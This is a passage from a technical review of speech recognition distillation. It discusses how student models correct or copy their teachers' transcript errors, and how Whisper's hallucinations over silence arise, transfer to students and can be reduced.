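| Ark-ASR, transcripts only | 3.48% | 10.22% | 7.74% | 3.75% | 7.17% |
| With on-policy distillation | 3.00% | 7.18% | 6.13% | 2.88% | 5.50% |
| With teacher data, then on-policy distillation | 1.95% | 5.92% | 5.39% | 2.45% | 4.56% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.07% | 5.57% | 5.45% | 2.81% | 5.05% |
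| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.50% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 2.20% | 4.05% |

On-policy distillation lowered the error rate on every test by 14% to 30%, without any new audio. Adding a stage of training on teacher-generated data brought another large improvement. Lin and colleagues suggest that this stage makes the student similar enough to the teacher for the later corrections to be useful, but the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens increased only slightly. They also don't report results for a model trained with this stage but without on-policy distillation, so ordinary pseudo-labels may account for much of the improvement.

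It is unclear whether Ark-ASR beat its teacher, because the paper doesn't give the size of the Qwen-ASR model used as the teacher. Ark-ASR has a lower error rate than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on four of the five tests, but a higher one than the 1.7-billion-parameter version on all five. The loss is still smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so it gives no reason to expect the student to beat the larger model.

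## Which transcript errors does a student correct, and which does it copy?

A student corrects a transcript error when most of the clips it treats as alike are labeled with the right word, and copies the error when most are labeled with the same wrong word. Random errors therefore do little harm, but a systematic error, which recurs with some feature of the audio such as an accent, can survive any amount of training data. Theory supports this account under strict assumptions, while the evidence from speech consists mostly of examples, with few counts of corrected and copied errors.

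### Two hundred wrong labels

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 clips of people saying "said", and 200 of them are labeled wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right in any large group of similar clips. Now suppose all 200 errors fall on one accent, which accounts for 250 of the clips. Of those 250 clips, 200 are labeled "side" and 50 are labeled "said".

A student that outputs the most probable word follows the most common label within each group of clips that it treats as alike.

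The labels are wrong on 20% of the clips in both cases, but the students' error rates on the same clips differ.

| Student | Errors at random | Errors on one accent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't distinguish the accent | 0% | 0% |
| Distinguishes the accent | 0% | 25% |
| Memorizes every clip | 20% | 20% |

The student that distinguishes the accent writes "side" for all 250 accented clips, including the 50 with correct labels, so it does worse than its labels. The student that doesn't distinguish it sees a single group in which 80% of the labels are right. More capable students can thus copy more errors, which may be why Huang, Wang and Gong found that bad transcripts hurt LSTMs more than plain networks. (A student that can't tell accents apart will usually transcribe accented speech badly for other reasons.)

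Whether the student corrects the error also depends on how often the error occurs within the accent. If 40% of the accented clips had the label "side" and the rest had "said", the student would write "said" for all of them, correcting the error even though it is systematic. At 60%, it would write "side" for all of them.

### Errors that the student can predict

A teacher's errors are rarely random in the strict sense, because a recognizer that always outputs its most probable transcript makes the same mistake every time it processes the same clip. Lang and colleagues make this objection to earlier theory, which treats bad labels as correct ones that a random process has corrupted. In practice, an error is random for a student if the student can't predict it from the audio features it uses. For example, a faint hum might make the teacher write "side", but a student whose features don't register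 the hum can't predict that error.

Burns and colleagues used synthetic labels to test how a supervisor's errors affect its student. When the student could easily simulate the errors, it barely improved on the supervisor. They argue that when the student can't predict the errors, enough data should let it do far better than the supervisor. They also warn that random errors are easy to construct but very unlike the human errors they ultimately care about. The same warning applies to the speech experiments with artificially damaged transcripts, which provide little evidence about what happens when a teacher mishears one accent.

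Lang and colleagues turn the idea of similar clips into a theorem. They call two examples neighbors if they are close in some chosen sense, such as two paraphrases of the same text. If a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, then copying the wrong label forces it to make mistakes on the neighbors too. Fitting the labels well overall then requires correcting the wrong one. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, the bound is

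student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5 × c)

Here α is the share of wrong labels, and c measures how widely the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. If there are no such connections, c is zero and the bound allows the two kinds of error to add up. In the accent example, the neighbors of a mislabeled clip are mostly other mislabeled clips, so the student is penalized little for copying the error.

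In a test on movie reviews, the teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews | Wrong labels from the rule | Student's error | Error limit from the theorem |
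|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The student corrected more than half of the rule's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The measured value of c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, as the theory would suggest. On reviews the rule did not label, the student was wrong 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Labeling such reviews is called coverage expansion, and the equivalent in speech recognition is transcribing the kinds of clips that a filter removed from the training data.

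The student's features matter as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It would then copy every error and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

### Disagreement and improvement

If a student learns from a teacher's labels and still disagrees with the teacher afterward, it may have rejected some of the teacher's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

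student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The teacher's error, the student's error and the disagreement between the two models are all average squared differences between predictions. If the teacher's error is 5 and the disagreement is 3.5, the student's error is at most 1.5.

In the proof, each model is a point in a space where squared distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. The student can reach only some points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. The correct answer is also reachable, by assumption. If the set of reachable points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct answer meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct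 answer is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

The result is attractive because anyone can measure disagreement without correct labels. But a student can also disagree with its teacher because it is worse. Distil-Whisper's two-layer student substituted more words than Whisper did, and its new mistakes add to the disagreement just as corrections would. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the student can represent the correct answer. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the correct answer and have a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows.

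Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simpler student, one that adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. They divide the teacher's squared error into a part that the student can represent with those features and a part that it can't:

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = A + representable part

A is the error the same student would have if it learned from correct labels. The student copies all of the transcript error that its features can represent and none of the rest. If one of its features tracks the accent, it can represent the "side" error and therefore copies it.

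| A | Representable part | Unrepresentable part | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The teacher's error is 5 in every row, while the student's ranges from 1.5 to 6. The student has a lower error than the teacher only if the unrepresentable part is larger than A. In the last row, which is one of Li and Cai's examples, it isn't, and the student does worse than the teacher. When A is zero, the unrepresentable part equals the disagreement, and the formula matches Charikar and colleagues' result.

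The most accurate teacher may therefore be the wrong one for a particular student. In Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when the errors were structured.

### Where the student's advantage comes from

These results take the student's features as given. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes three ways a student can gain an advantage.

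In the first case, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its training labels because its regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, was too weak. A student with a suitable penalty can smooth out some of that noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above the best value, no choice of penalty for the student can make it better than the teacher in this way. A student might be able to improve on a speech teacher that overfitted ten hours of labeled audio.

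The second way works even if the teacher's penalty is ideal. Pretraining has already made the student favor patterns that suit the task, so it can learn those from the labels more easily than it learns the teacher's errors. In the simulations, the student beat a well-tuned teacher when the student's learned features were strongly related to the task, but never when they had little relation to it.

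In the third, the task combines an easy skill specific to it and a hard skill that many tasks share. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The teacher can pass on vocabulary and grammar, which are easy but specific, while the student already has the reasoning ability from pretraining. In speech, a student with a strong pretrained encoder might learn a new language's spelling from a weak teacher while relying on its existing ability to tell sounds apart. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill and lose its advantage.

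### How far the formulas apply to speech

Speech recognizers break most of the assumptions behind these formulas. Charikar and colleagues measure squared error, as do Li and Cai, but a recognizer's training loss depends on the probability it assigns to the transcript. Li and Cai's student is also linear, so training it on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set separately. This property fails when developers adjust many layers of a recognizer at once, as they normally do. Moniri and Hassani's third analysis lets the features change, but only for one training step.

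Transcribing speech also differs from predicting numbers. A model that gives "said" a probability of 55% writes the same word as one that gives it 99%, though their squared errors differ greatly. A small change in probability near 50% can alter the output for thousands of clips. In a decoder like Whisper's, a wrong word also changes the probabilities of the words after it. The formulas help explain which errors a speech student is likely to copy, but they are not suitable for calculating its WER.

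### Speaker names and Welsh in Whisper

Early versions of Whisper often wrote a plausible but almost always wrong name for the speaker. According to Radford and colleagues, this happened because many of the web transcripts include speakers' names, which the 30 seconds of audio that the model processes rarely reveal.

The speaker names in the transcripts may well have been correct, since a captioner who watches an interview knows who is talking. The names also vary from one recording to the next, so no single wrong name could become the most common label for every voice. But the transcripts repeatedly put a name at the start of a speaker's turn, and the model learned to do the same. It usually had no way to determine the name, so it wrote a likely one. More transcripts of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior.

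The speaker-name error was easy to fix because it is visible in the text. A brief final round of training on transcripts without speaker names removed it. Nobody had to correct any transcripts, because the collection already included enough without the error.

Whisper translated Welsh poorly because of wrong language labels in its training data. The data supposedly included 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French, Spanish or Russian. But Whisper scored only 13 on Welsh translation in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Radford and colleagues inspected the Welsh data and found that most of it was English speech with English captions, which their language detector had mistaken for Welsh.

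"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" suggests that errors like this may partly explain why the amount of training data for a language predicts Whisper's transcription accuracy better than its translation scores. Most of the apparent data for a language can be useless, as in Welsh. The amount of data accounts for 83% of the variation in transcription accuracy between languages (on logarithmic scales), but only 24% of the variation in translation scores.

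It is less clear that Whisper copied an error here. English and Welsh sound different, so a capable model could learn to write English words for the English clips and still translate real Welsh. The mislabeled clips may have done harm mainly by making the Welsh training data look larger than it was. They may also have weakened the link between the Welsh label and Welsh speech. Retraining Whisper without these clips would have separated the two explanations, but Radford and colleagues didn't do this.

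### Accent errors in *Pseudo2Real*

*Pseudo2Real* gives the clearest examples of a student speech model copying its teacher's errors. The experiments use AfriSpeech-200, a collection of English speech in 120 African accents. In one training clip, the speaker says "said" and the teacher's label has "side". A student trained on such labels transcribed "an audience member said later" as "audience will be a side later".

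Training on a teacher's labels can also make a student get a word wrong that it used to get right. The teacher had turned "has survived" into "as a vif". Whisper tiny correctly transcribed "if the child survives" in a test clip before training on these labels, but afterward it wrote "if the child is a vice".

In a third case, the teacher added the words "full stop" to the end of a sentence, and the student did the same on a test sentence. *Pseudo2Real* treats these words as invented because they don't appear in the reference transcript. But the teacher would produce the same label if the speaker had dictated the punctuation aloud, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked the recording. If the speaker did say "full stop", the student learned to transcribe the spoken words, and the test counted a difference in style as an error.

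These are selected examples, and *Pseudo2Real* doesn't count how many of the teacher's errors each student repeats. Its main contribution is a way to subtract the errors from the student's parameters. It needs human transcripts for some accents, called the source, but only audio for the target accents:

1. Train a copy of Whisper on the human transcripts of the source recordings.
2. Train a second copy on a teacher's pseudo-labels for the same recordings.
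3. Subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. The two models started out identical and trained on the same audio, so the difference should mainly reflect the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Train a third copy on pseudo-labels for the target recordings, then add a fraction of the difference to its parameters.

In symbols, with θ for a model's parameters,

corrected θ = θ(target, pseudo-labels) + λ × [ θ(source, human) − θ(source, pseudo-labels) ]

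The source recordings also determine λ, the size of the correction. Values of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked best, and much larger ones made the model worse.

The experiments cover ten accents in two groups of five, and each group serves once as the source and once as the target. The main comparison is self-training, because the teacher and student are the same version of Whisper. The table gives the average word error rate (WER) for the ten accents.

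| Training | Whisper tiny | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Human transcripts, source accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Pseudo-labels, target accents | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| The same, filtered by confidence | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| The same, corrected by a language model | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| *Pseudo2Real* | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts, target accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

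Students trained on plain pseudo-labels had a lower word error rate than their teachers, by 17 points for the tiny model and 8 for the small model. A student can therefore copy some accent errors and still be more accurate than its teacher overall. Filtering the pseudo-labels by confidence made little difference.

The correction lowered the tiny model's WER by another 35%, but much of this probably came from suppressing runaway text. On the four accents where the WER was above 100% with plain pseudo-labels, it fell from an average of 130% to 66%. On the other six, it fell from 62% to 52%. Surprisingly, the corrected model also did better on average than the one trained on human transcripts of the target accents. *Pseudo2Real* compares the two models on Twi and Igbo and finds that the main difference is that the corrected model inserted fewer words. On Twi, it inserted 262 words, while the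 model trained on human transcripts inserted 670. The Twi test has only 58 clips, so a few repetition loops could produce a difference this large.

The small model is a better test of whether the method corrects misheard words, because its output is less unstable. The correction lowered its average WER by only 2.2 points, about a third of the gap to a model trained on human transcripts of the target accents. Much of the shortfall comes from Hausa speakers, whose WER rose from 58% to 78%, while the average for the other nine accents fell from 46% to 41%. The method assumes that the teacher makes the same errors in the source and target accents, which may not hold for Hausa speakers.

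Further experiments used other versions of Whisper as the teacher for one group of five accents. The first row for each student gives the WER with plain pseudo-labels.

| Student | Small teacher | Medium teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, pseudo-labels | 58.4% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Whisper tiny, *Pseudo2Real* | 53.5% | 53.3% | 48.5% |
| Whisper small, pseudo-labels | – | 42.7% | 45.0% |
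| Whisper small, *Pseudo2Real* | – | 40.5% | 45.4% |

Both students learned more from the medium teacher's labels than from the large teacher's. This fits Li and Cai's argument that the most accurate teacher isn't always the most useful, but *Pseudo2Real* doesn't report how accurate the two teachers' labels were. The large model may have transcribed these accents less accurately than the medium one.

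With the large teacher and small student, the correction raised the WER slightly, again because of Hausa speakers. A variant divides the source speakers into eight groups by voice similarity, computes a correction for each group and averages the corrections. This lowered the WER to 41.9%, which suggests that the teacher's errors vary between groups of speakers and that a single correction for everyone can miss them.

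### What a student can know that its labels don't contain

A student can correct a scattered error if enough similar clips have the right label, but it generally needs information from outside those labels to correct a recurring one. Speech developers supply this information in six main ways, and the "side" error shows how the methods differ.

| Source | What it adds | Can it correct "side" for "said" in one accent? |
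|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Features learned from other recordings | Yes, if the features place the accented word close to other speakers' "said" |
| Language model | Which words tend to follow which | Often, because "side" rarely fits the sentence |
| Filtering | A second opinion on each label | Yes, if the second source transcribes the accent correctly |
| Augmentation (distorted training audio) | The fact that distortion leaves the words unchanged | No, because the label is still "side" |
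| Longer context | Earlier text or later audio | Sometimes, if it makes the meaning clear |
| Human transcripts | The words that the speaker said | Yes, if they cover this accent or one with the same error |

Augmentation can still make a student more accurate than its teacher, as in noisy student training, because the student may learn to recognize "said" in noise that would cause the teacher to get it wrong. But the student also copies the teacher's error of transcribing an accented "said" as "side", and learns to make it in that noise too.

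A language model can correct "side" because the error breaks the grammar, but it can't tell whether a patient took fifteen or fifty pills. *Pseudo2Real* trained a language model to correct Whisper's transcripts, using pairs of Whisper and human transcripts from the source accents. Training on the corrected transcripts lowered the tiny student's average WER by 5.5 points but raised the small student's by 8.4. Nearly all of that increase came from one accent, Ijaw, where the WER reached 137%. On the other nine accents, the small student did about as well with the corrected transcripts as with the originals.

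Longer context can help the teacher, as in Google's voice search experiment, or the student. Whisper's developers sometimes gave the decoder the preceding part of the transcript during training, hoping it would learn to use earlier text to resolve unclear audio. For example, if the speaker's name appeared in that text, the model would not have to guess it.

These sources often overlap. Distil-Whisper's filter, for example, used existing transcripts. *Pseudo2Real* calls its target accents unlabeled, but its correction uses information from human transcripts of other accents.

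Human transcripts are also needed to tell whether a student is more accurate than its teacher, which no amount of unlabeled audio can show. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers, the students and all their predictions are identical. Only the correct answers differ, so nobody could tell the two situations apart without some correct labels. A student trained on a certain teacher's labels has a squared error 3 points lower than that teacher's in one situation and 1 point higher in the other.

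A developer may need only a small number of correct labels. Li and Cai analyze the case where the developer uses them to decide how much weight to give each of several teachers. They show that the expected loss from a poor choice shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels and grows with the number of teachers, but not with the size of the student. The proof covers only linear students and labels drawn from the same mixture of recordings that the student will transcribe. A random sample of speech may contain few clips in a rare accent, so a developer who suspects an error like "side" would have to collect and check recordings from speakers with that accent.

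## How do hallucinated transcriptions pass from teacher to student?

Invented text can pass from teacher to student through the labels when a filter fails to remove it. Even without bad labels, a student can acquire the teacher's tendency to produce text during silence. Developers often build the student from parts of the teacher and then train it only on clips that contain speech, so training doesn't correct this tendency. In the few published comparisons, Distil-Whisper models invent text about as often as Whisper. These comparisons don't prove that the tendency came from Whisper, because recognizers can also develop it without a Whisper teacher.

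### Invented, misheard and repeated text

A recognizer that writes "this guy" for "the sky" has made an ordinary mistake, because the two phrases sound alike. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish mishearing from hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from real clips. Whisper small misheard "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which is mostly wrong but follows the sounds. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated "Thank you." when the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper".

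Barański and colleagues count repetition loops as hallucinations, while Atwany and colleagues put them in a separate category. The distinction matters for filtering because a program can find a loop from the text alone, but an invented sentence may look normal.

When a clip contains speech, it is often hard to tell whether a wrong transcript is a hallucination or just a severe recognition error. In the study by Atwany and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed only 71% of the time. Non-speech audio avoids this problem because any text is wrong. Even so, published hallucination rates on such audio for a single model, Whisper large-v3, range from 40% to 100%, depending on the recordings, the software that runs the model and what counts as text. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counts any output, and more than half of what it counted was the single word "so". Zolkepli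 reports separate rates for words and for any output.

| Study | Audio | What counts | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files of noise, natural sounds and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of empty-room noise | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 clips of city sounds | Any output | 99.97% |

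### From captions to Whisper

Whisper's hallucinations come largely from a small set of phrases. After removing loops, Barański and colleagues found that two phrases made up 35% of the hallucinations in their collection.

| Output | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.8% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.3% |
| "so" | 3.8% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.6% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.5% |

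Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos. Whisper probably learned to produce the subtitle credit to Amara from captions that show a credit or sign-off over closing music or silence, since people don't normally read such credits aloud. This is an inference from the wording.

A credit over closing music is a systematic error, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. OpenAI's handling of silence may have made it worse. Suppose that 90 of every 100 music segments have no caption and the other ten have "thanks for watching". The most common label is then the correct one. But OpenAI kept only a sample of the segments without speech. If it kept one in ten of the uncaptioned segments and all of the captioned ones, nine correct labels would remain against ten wrong ones, and the model's most probable output would be "thanks for watching". (OpenAI has not published the real proportions.)

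The decoder's knowledge of language adds to the problem. By Bayes' rule,

P(text | audio) = P(text) × P(audio | text) / P(audio)

When speech is clear, P(audio | text) is far higher for the right words than for any others, so it determines the result. Room noise fits every sentence equally poorly, so the result depends on P(text), which is highest for text that is common in captions. Only the empty transcript should fit the noise well, but captions paired with silent audio weaken that advantage.

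A recognizer without this kind of decoder does much better. On the city sounds, Wang and colleagues measured an output rate of 13.52% for a CTC model from NVIDIA. That model was also trained on different data, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

The particular noise has little influence on what Whisper writes. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to several lengths, and the same sound usually produced different text at different lengths. The hallucination rate was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Adding silence to recordings of speech also caused hallucinations or loops in 17.1% of cases.

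### Inventions in real interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper hallucinates when transcribing conversation. In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 interview clips through the service twice and checked by hand the passages that differed between the two runs. The clips came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a control group.

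Whisper invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the search would have missed invented text that was identical in both runs. The rest of the transcript was often accurate. In one clip, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added text about him killing people.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Of all the invented passages, 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained imitations of a video presenter, thanks to viewers or website addresses. A few fell into more than one group.

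The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of the audio in their clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the paper's regression, a difference of that size raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. The observed rate was over 40% higher for speakers with aphasia, so pauses seem to explain only part of the difference.

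These rates describe the service as it was in 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test that December, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev produced no comparable inventions on those clips. However, the comparison favors the other services because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed.

### Inventions that survive filtering

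A developer who uses Whisper as a teacher will get some hallucinated transcriptions as labels. Whether a filter removes one depends on its wording and the length of the clip.

If Whisper adds "thank you for watching" to a 20-word clip, those four words are a 20% difference from the existing transcript, so Distil-Whisper's 10% limit excludes the label. In a 50-word clip they are only an 8% difference, and the label stays in the training data if it has no more than one other error. Most of Distil-Whisper's training clips were short, so this filter probably caught most of the added phrases.

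A list of stock phrases like Granary's can't cover every hallucination. Barański and colleagues found that about a third of the hallucinations in their results were texts that appeared only once. Zolkepli merged four public lists, including Granary's, into one of 40,891 phrases, but only 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on real recordings without speech exactly matched a phrase on it.

The hallucinations that a phrase list misses are mostly rare, and a student is unlikely to repeat any of them word for word. But they can still teach it to output text when there is no speech. Suppose ten clips of traffic noise are labeled with ten different invented sentences. The errors in wording average out, but the student still learns to write something for traffic noise because every label contains text.

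Few clear examples exist of a student learning an invented phrase from a teacher's labels. The "full stop" in the accent experiments is a possible case, but the speaker may have said those words. Granary is public, so researchers could measure this transfer by counting the clips that have a transcript but no speech.

### The silence that filtering removes

Zolkepli argues that the habit also passes to students when filtering works. The argument has four steps:

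1. Whisper writes text over silence, music and noise.
2. The filter recognizes many of these transcripts as bad and removes the clips.
3. The remaining clips contain speech, so the student has almost no examples for which the correct transcript is empty.
4. The student learns to transcribe speech as Whisper does, and nothing in its training discourages it from writing over silence.

Makers of speech collections usually cut recordings to the parts where people talk, which also hides the problem before any filter runs. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and kept the clips whose output either repeated a token at least six times in a row or contained words when a separate speech detector found no voice.

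| Collection | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|
| AudioSet (YouTube clips, not cut to speech) | 54.70% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphone) | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech) | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 (earnings calls) | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 0.05% |

Zolkepli attributes the difference between AudioSet and GigaSpeech to the cutting. But AudioSet covers hundreds of categories of sound, including many clips that never contained speech, which could also explain the difference. Running Whisper on the same podcasts before and after cutting would separate the two explanations.

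The argument explains why training would not remove the tendency to hallucinate, but not how the student gets it. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper probably get it from parameters copied from Whisper. If the copied layers make "thanks for watching" a likely output after silence, the students start with the same tendency, and training on speech does not directly penalize it. NVIDIA started Canary from one of its own recognizers, so Canary could get the tendency from Whisper only through labels.

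### Does the teacher matter?

Zolkepli's main tables cover three OpenAI models and two versions of Whisper that the company Mesolitica adapted to Malay. The OpenAI models include one teacher and its student, because large-v2 generated most of large-v3's training labels. Turbo is a reduced version of large-v3 with four decoder layers instead of 32. Zolkepli presents no measurements of Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper, Canary or Parakeet.

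| Clips for which the model wrote words | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-room noise (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

The rates fall with each model but stay high. On the room noise, large-v3 and turbo differ by one clip. Large-v3 may have learned to output text for silent audio from large-v2's labels, but it could also have learned this from the million hours of audio with weak transcripts in its training data.

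A lack of silent examples can't be the whole explanation either, because Whisper's training data included some, labeled with a "no speech" marker. Software that runs Whisper can use the marker's probability to decide whether to discard the text, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has no setting for this. The tests above also used simple decoding without OpenAI's usual safeguards, which may partly explain why their rates are higher than those of Barański and colleagues.

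Recognizers can also learn to hallucinate without Whisper's labels. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko et al., 2024) describes the first version of Canary and mentions no Whisper pseudo-labels in its account of the model's transcripts. The researchers ran Canary on 48 hours of music and noise and counted the hallucinated characters.

| Model | Invented characters per minute |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 114.8 |
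| Canary, trained without non-speech audio | 95.6 |
| Canary, trained with non-speech audio | 70.8 |

Some of the music includes singing, so not all of these characters are hallucinated. Still, the first Canary output nearly as many as Whisper. An encoder-decoder model trained only on speech may output text for music simply because every training clip had a transcript.

### Direct tests of students

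*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the relevant models on recordings from African parliaments in which nobody speaks. It replaced empty transcripts with a placeholder word to calculate a WER. A model that writes nothing scores 0%, and a score of 42% corresponds to about 42 invented words per 100 clips.

| Model | WER on clips without speech |
|---|---|
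| Whisper large-v3 | 41.9% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 43.3% |
| Canary-1B-flash | 71.0% |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | 73.1% |
| Parakeet-RNNT-1.1B | 211.6% |

Distil-Whisper produced about as much text as its teacher, as expected if it learned to hallucinate from it. The NVIDIA models produced considerably more than Whisper, so copying Whisper can't fully explain their behavior. The last two are transducers, so the problem isn't limited to decoders like Whisper's.

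This test has some weaknesses. Five commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all scored between 43% and 46%. It would be odd for such different systems to invent almost the same number of words, so some of the clips may contain faint speech. The test also comes from Intron Health, a company whose own newest model scored 0%.

Atwany and colleagues compared Distil-Whisper large-v2 with its teacher on up to 1,000 speech clips from each of 13 test sets. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to classify each transcript as containing hallucinations or not.

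| Speech | Whisper large-v2 | Distil-Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Conversation (VoxCeleb) | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Medical consultations | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Air traffic control | 19.6% | 29.6% |
| Speech with noise designed to cause errors | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Average of all 13 sets | 11.7% | 12.0% |

The student had a lower rate on six sets, a higher rate on six and the same rate on one. It did better on conversation, which fits with Distil-Whisper's developers finding fewer inserted words in long recordings. It did worse on unusual speech and heavy noise. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human reviewer only 60% of the time, so small differences in this table are not reliable.

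Neither study reports which phrases the students produced over silence, though those phrases would be better evidence of inheritance. If a student trained from scratch on Whisper's labels produced "subtitles by the amara org community", and an otherwise identical student trained on human labels produced something else, the phrase would almost certainly have come from Whisper.

### Removing silence and stock phrases

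The simplest remedy is to remove silent passages before Whisper processes the recording. A speech detector, a small model that marks where people talk, can do this. Developers can also delete loops and stock phrases from the finished transcript.

Barański and colleagues compared these methods by adding noises before or after speech that Whisper otherwise transcribes correctly, so nearly all the errors below come from the added noises.

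| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and stock phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero, then deleting loops and stock phrases | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters because noise that it mistakes for speech still reaches Whisper. Even a good detector fails on some sounds. According to Wang and colleagues, Silero was right about only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of everyday noises.

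Deleting phrases creates a different problem when a speaker really says "thanks for watching", because the transcript then loses those words. Barański and colleagues therefore left very common expressions off their list, including "thank you", the phrase that Whisper hallucinates most often.

These methods also help when Whisper labels training data, but they don't change the student. Its users would need a speech detector too.

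### Tuning a few attention heads

Wang and colleagues tried to change as little of Whisper as possible. Each of large-v3's 32 decoder layers has 20 self-attention heads, which separately calculate how much each earlier token should influence the next one. For each of the 20 head numbers, they switched off the head with that number in every layer and measured how often the model still produced text when given city sounds. Three of the head numbers had the largest effect on how often this happened.

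They then trained only those heads on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts.

| Version of large-v3 | Output on non-speech | WER, LibriSpeech clean | WER, LibriSpeech harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads per layer switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads per layer trained (Calm-Whisper) | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

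Training the whole decoder on silence alone produced a model that no longer transcribes anything. Training only three heads per layer removed most of the output on non-speech and raised WER by less than 0.1 points. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used the same city sounds to choose the heads, decide how much to train and report the final rate. LibriSpeech is also clear, continuous reading, so it may not show whether the tuned model skips quiet or hesitant speech.

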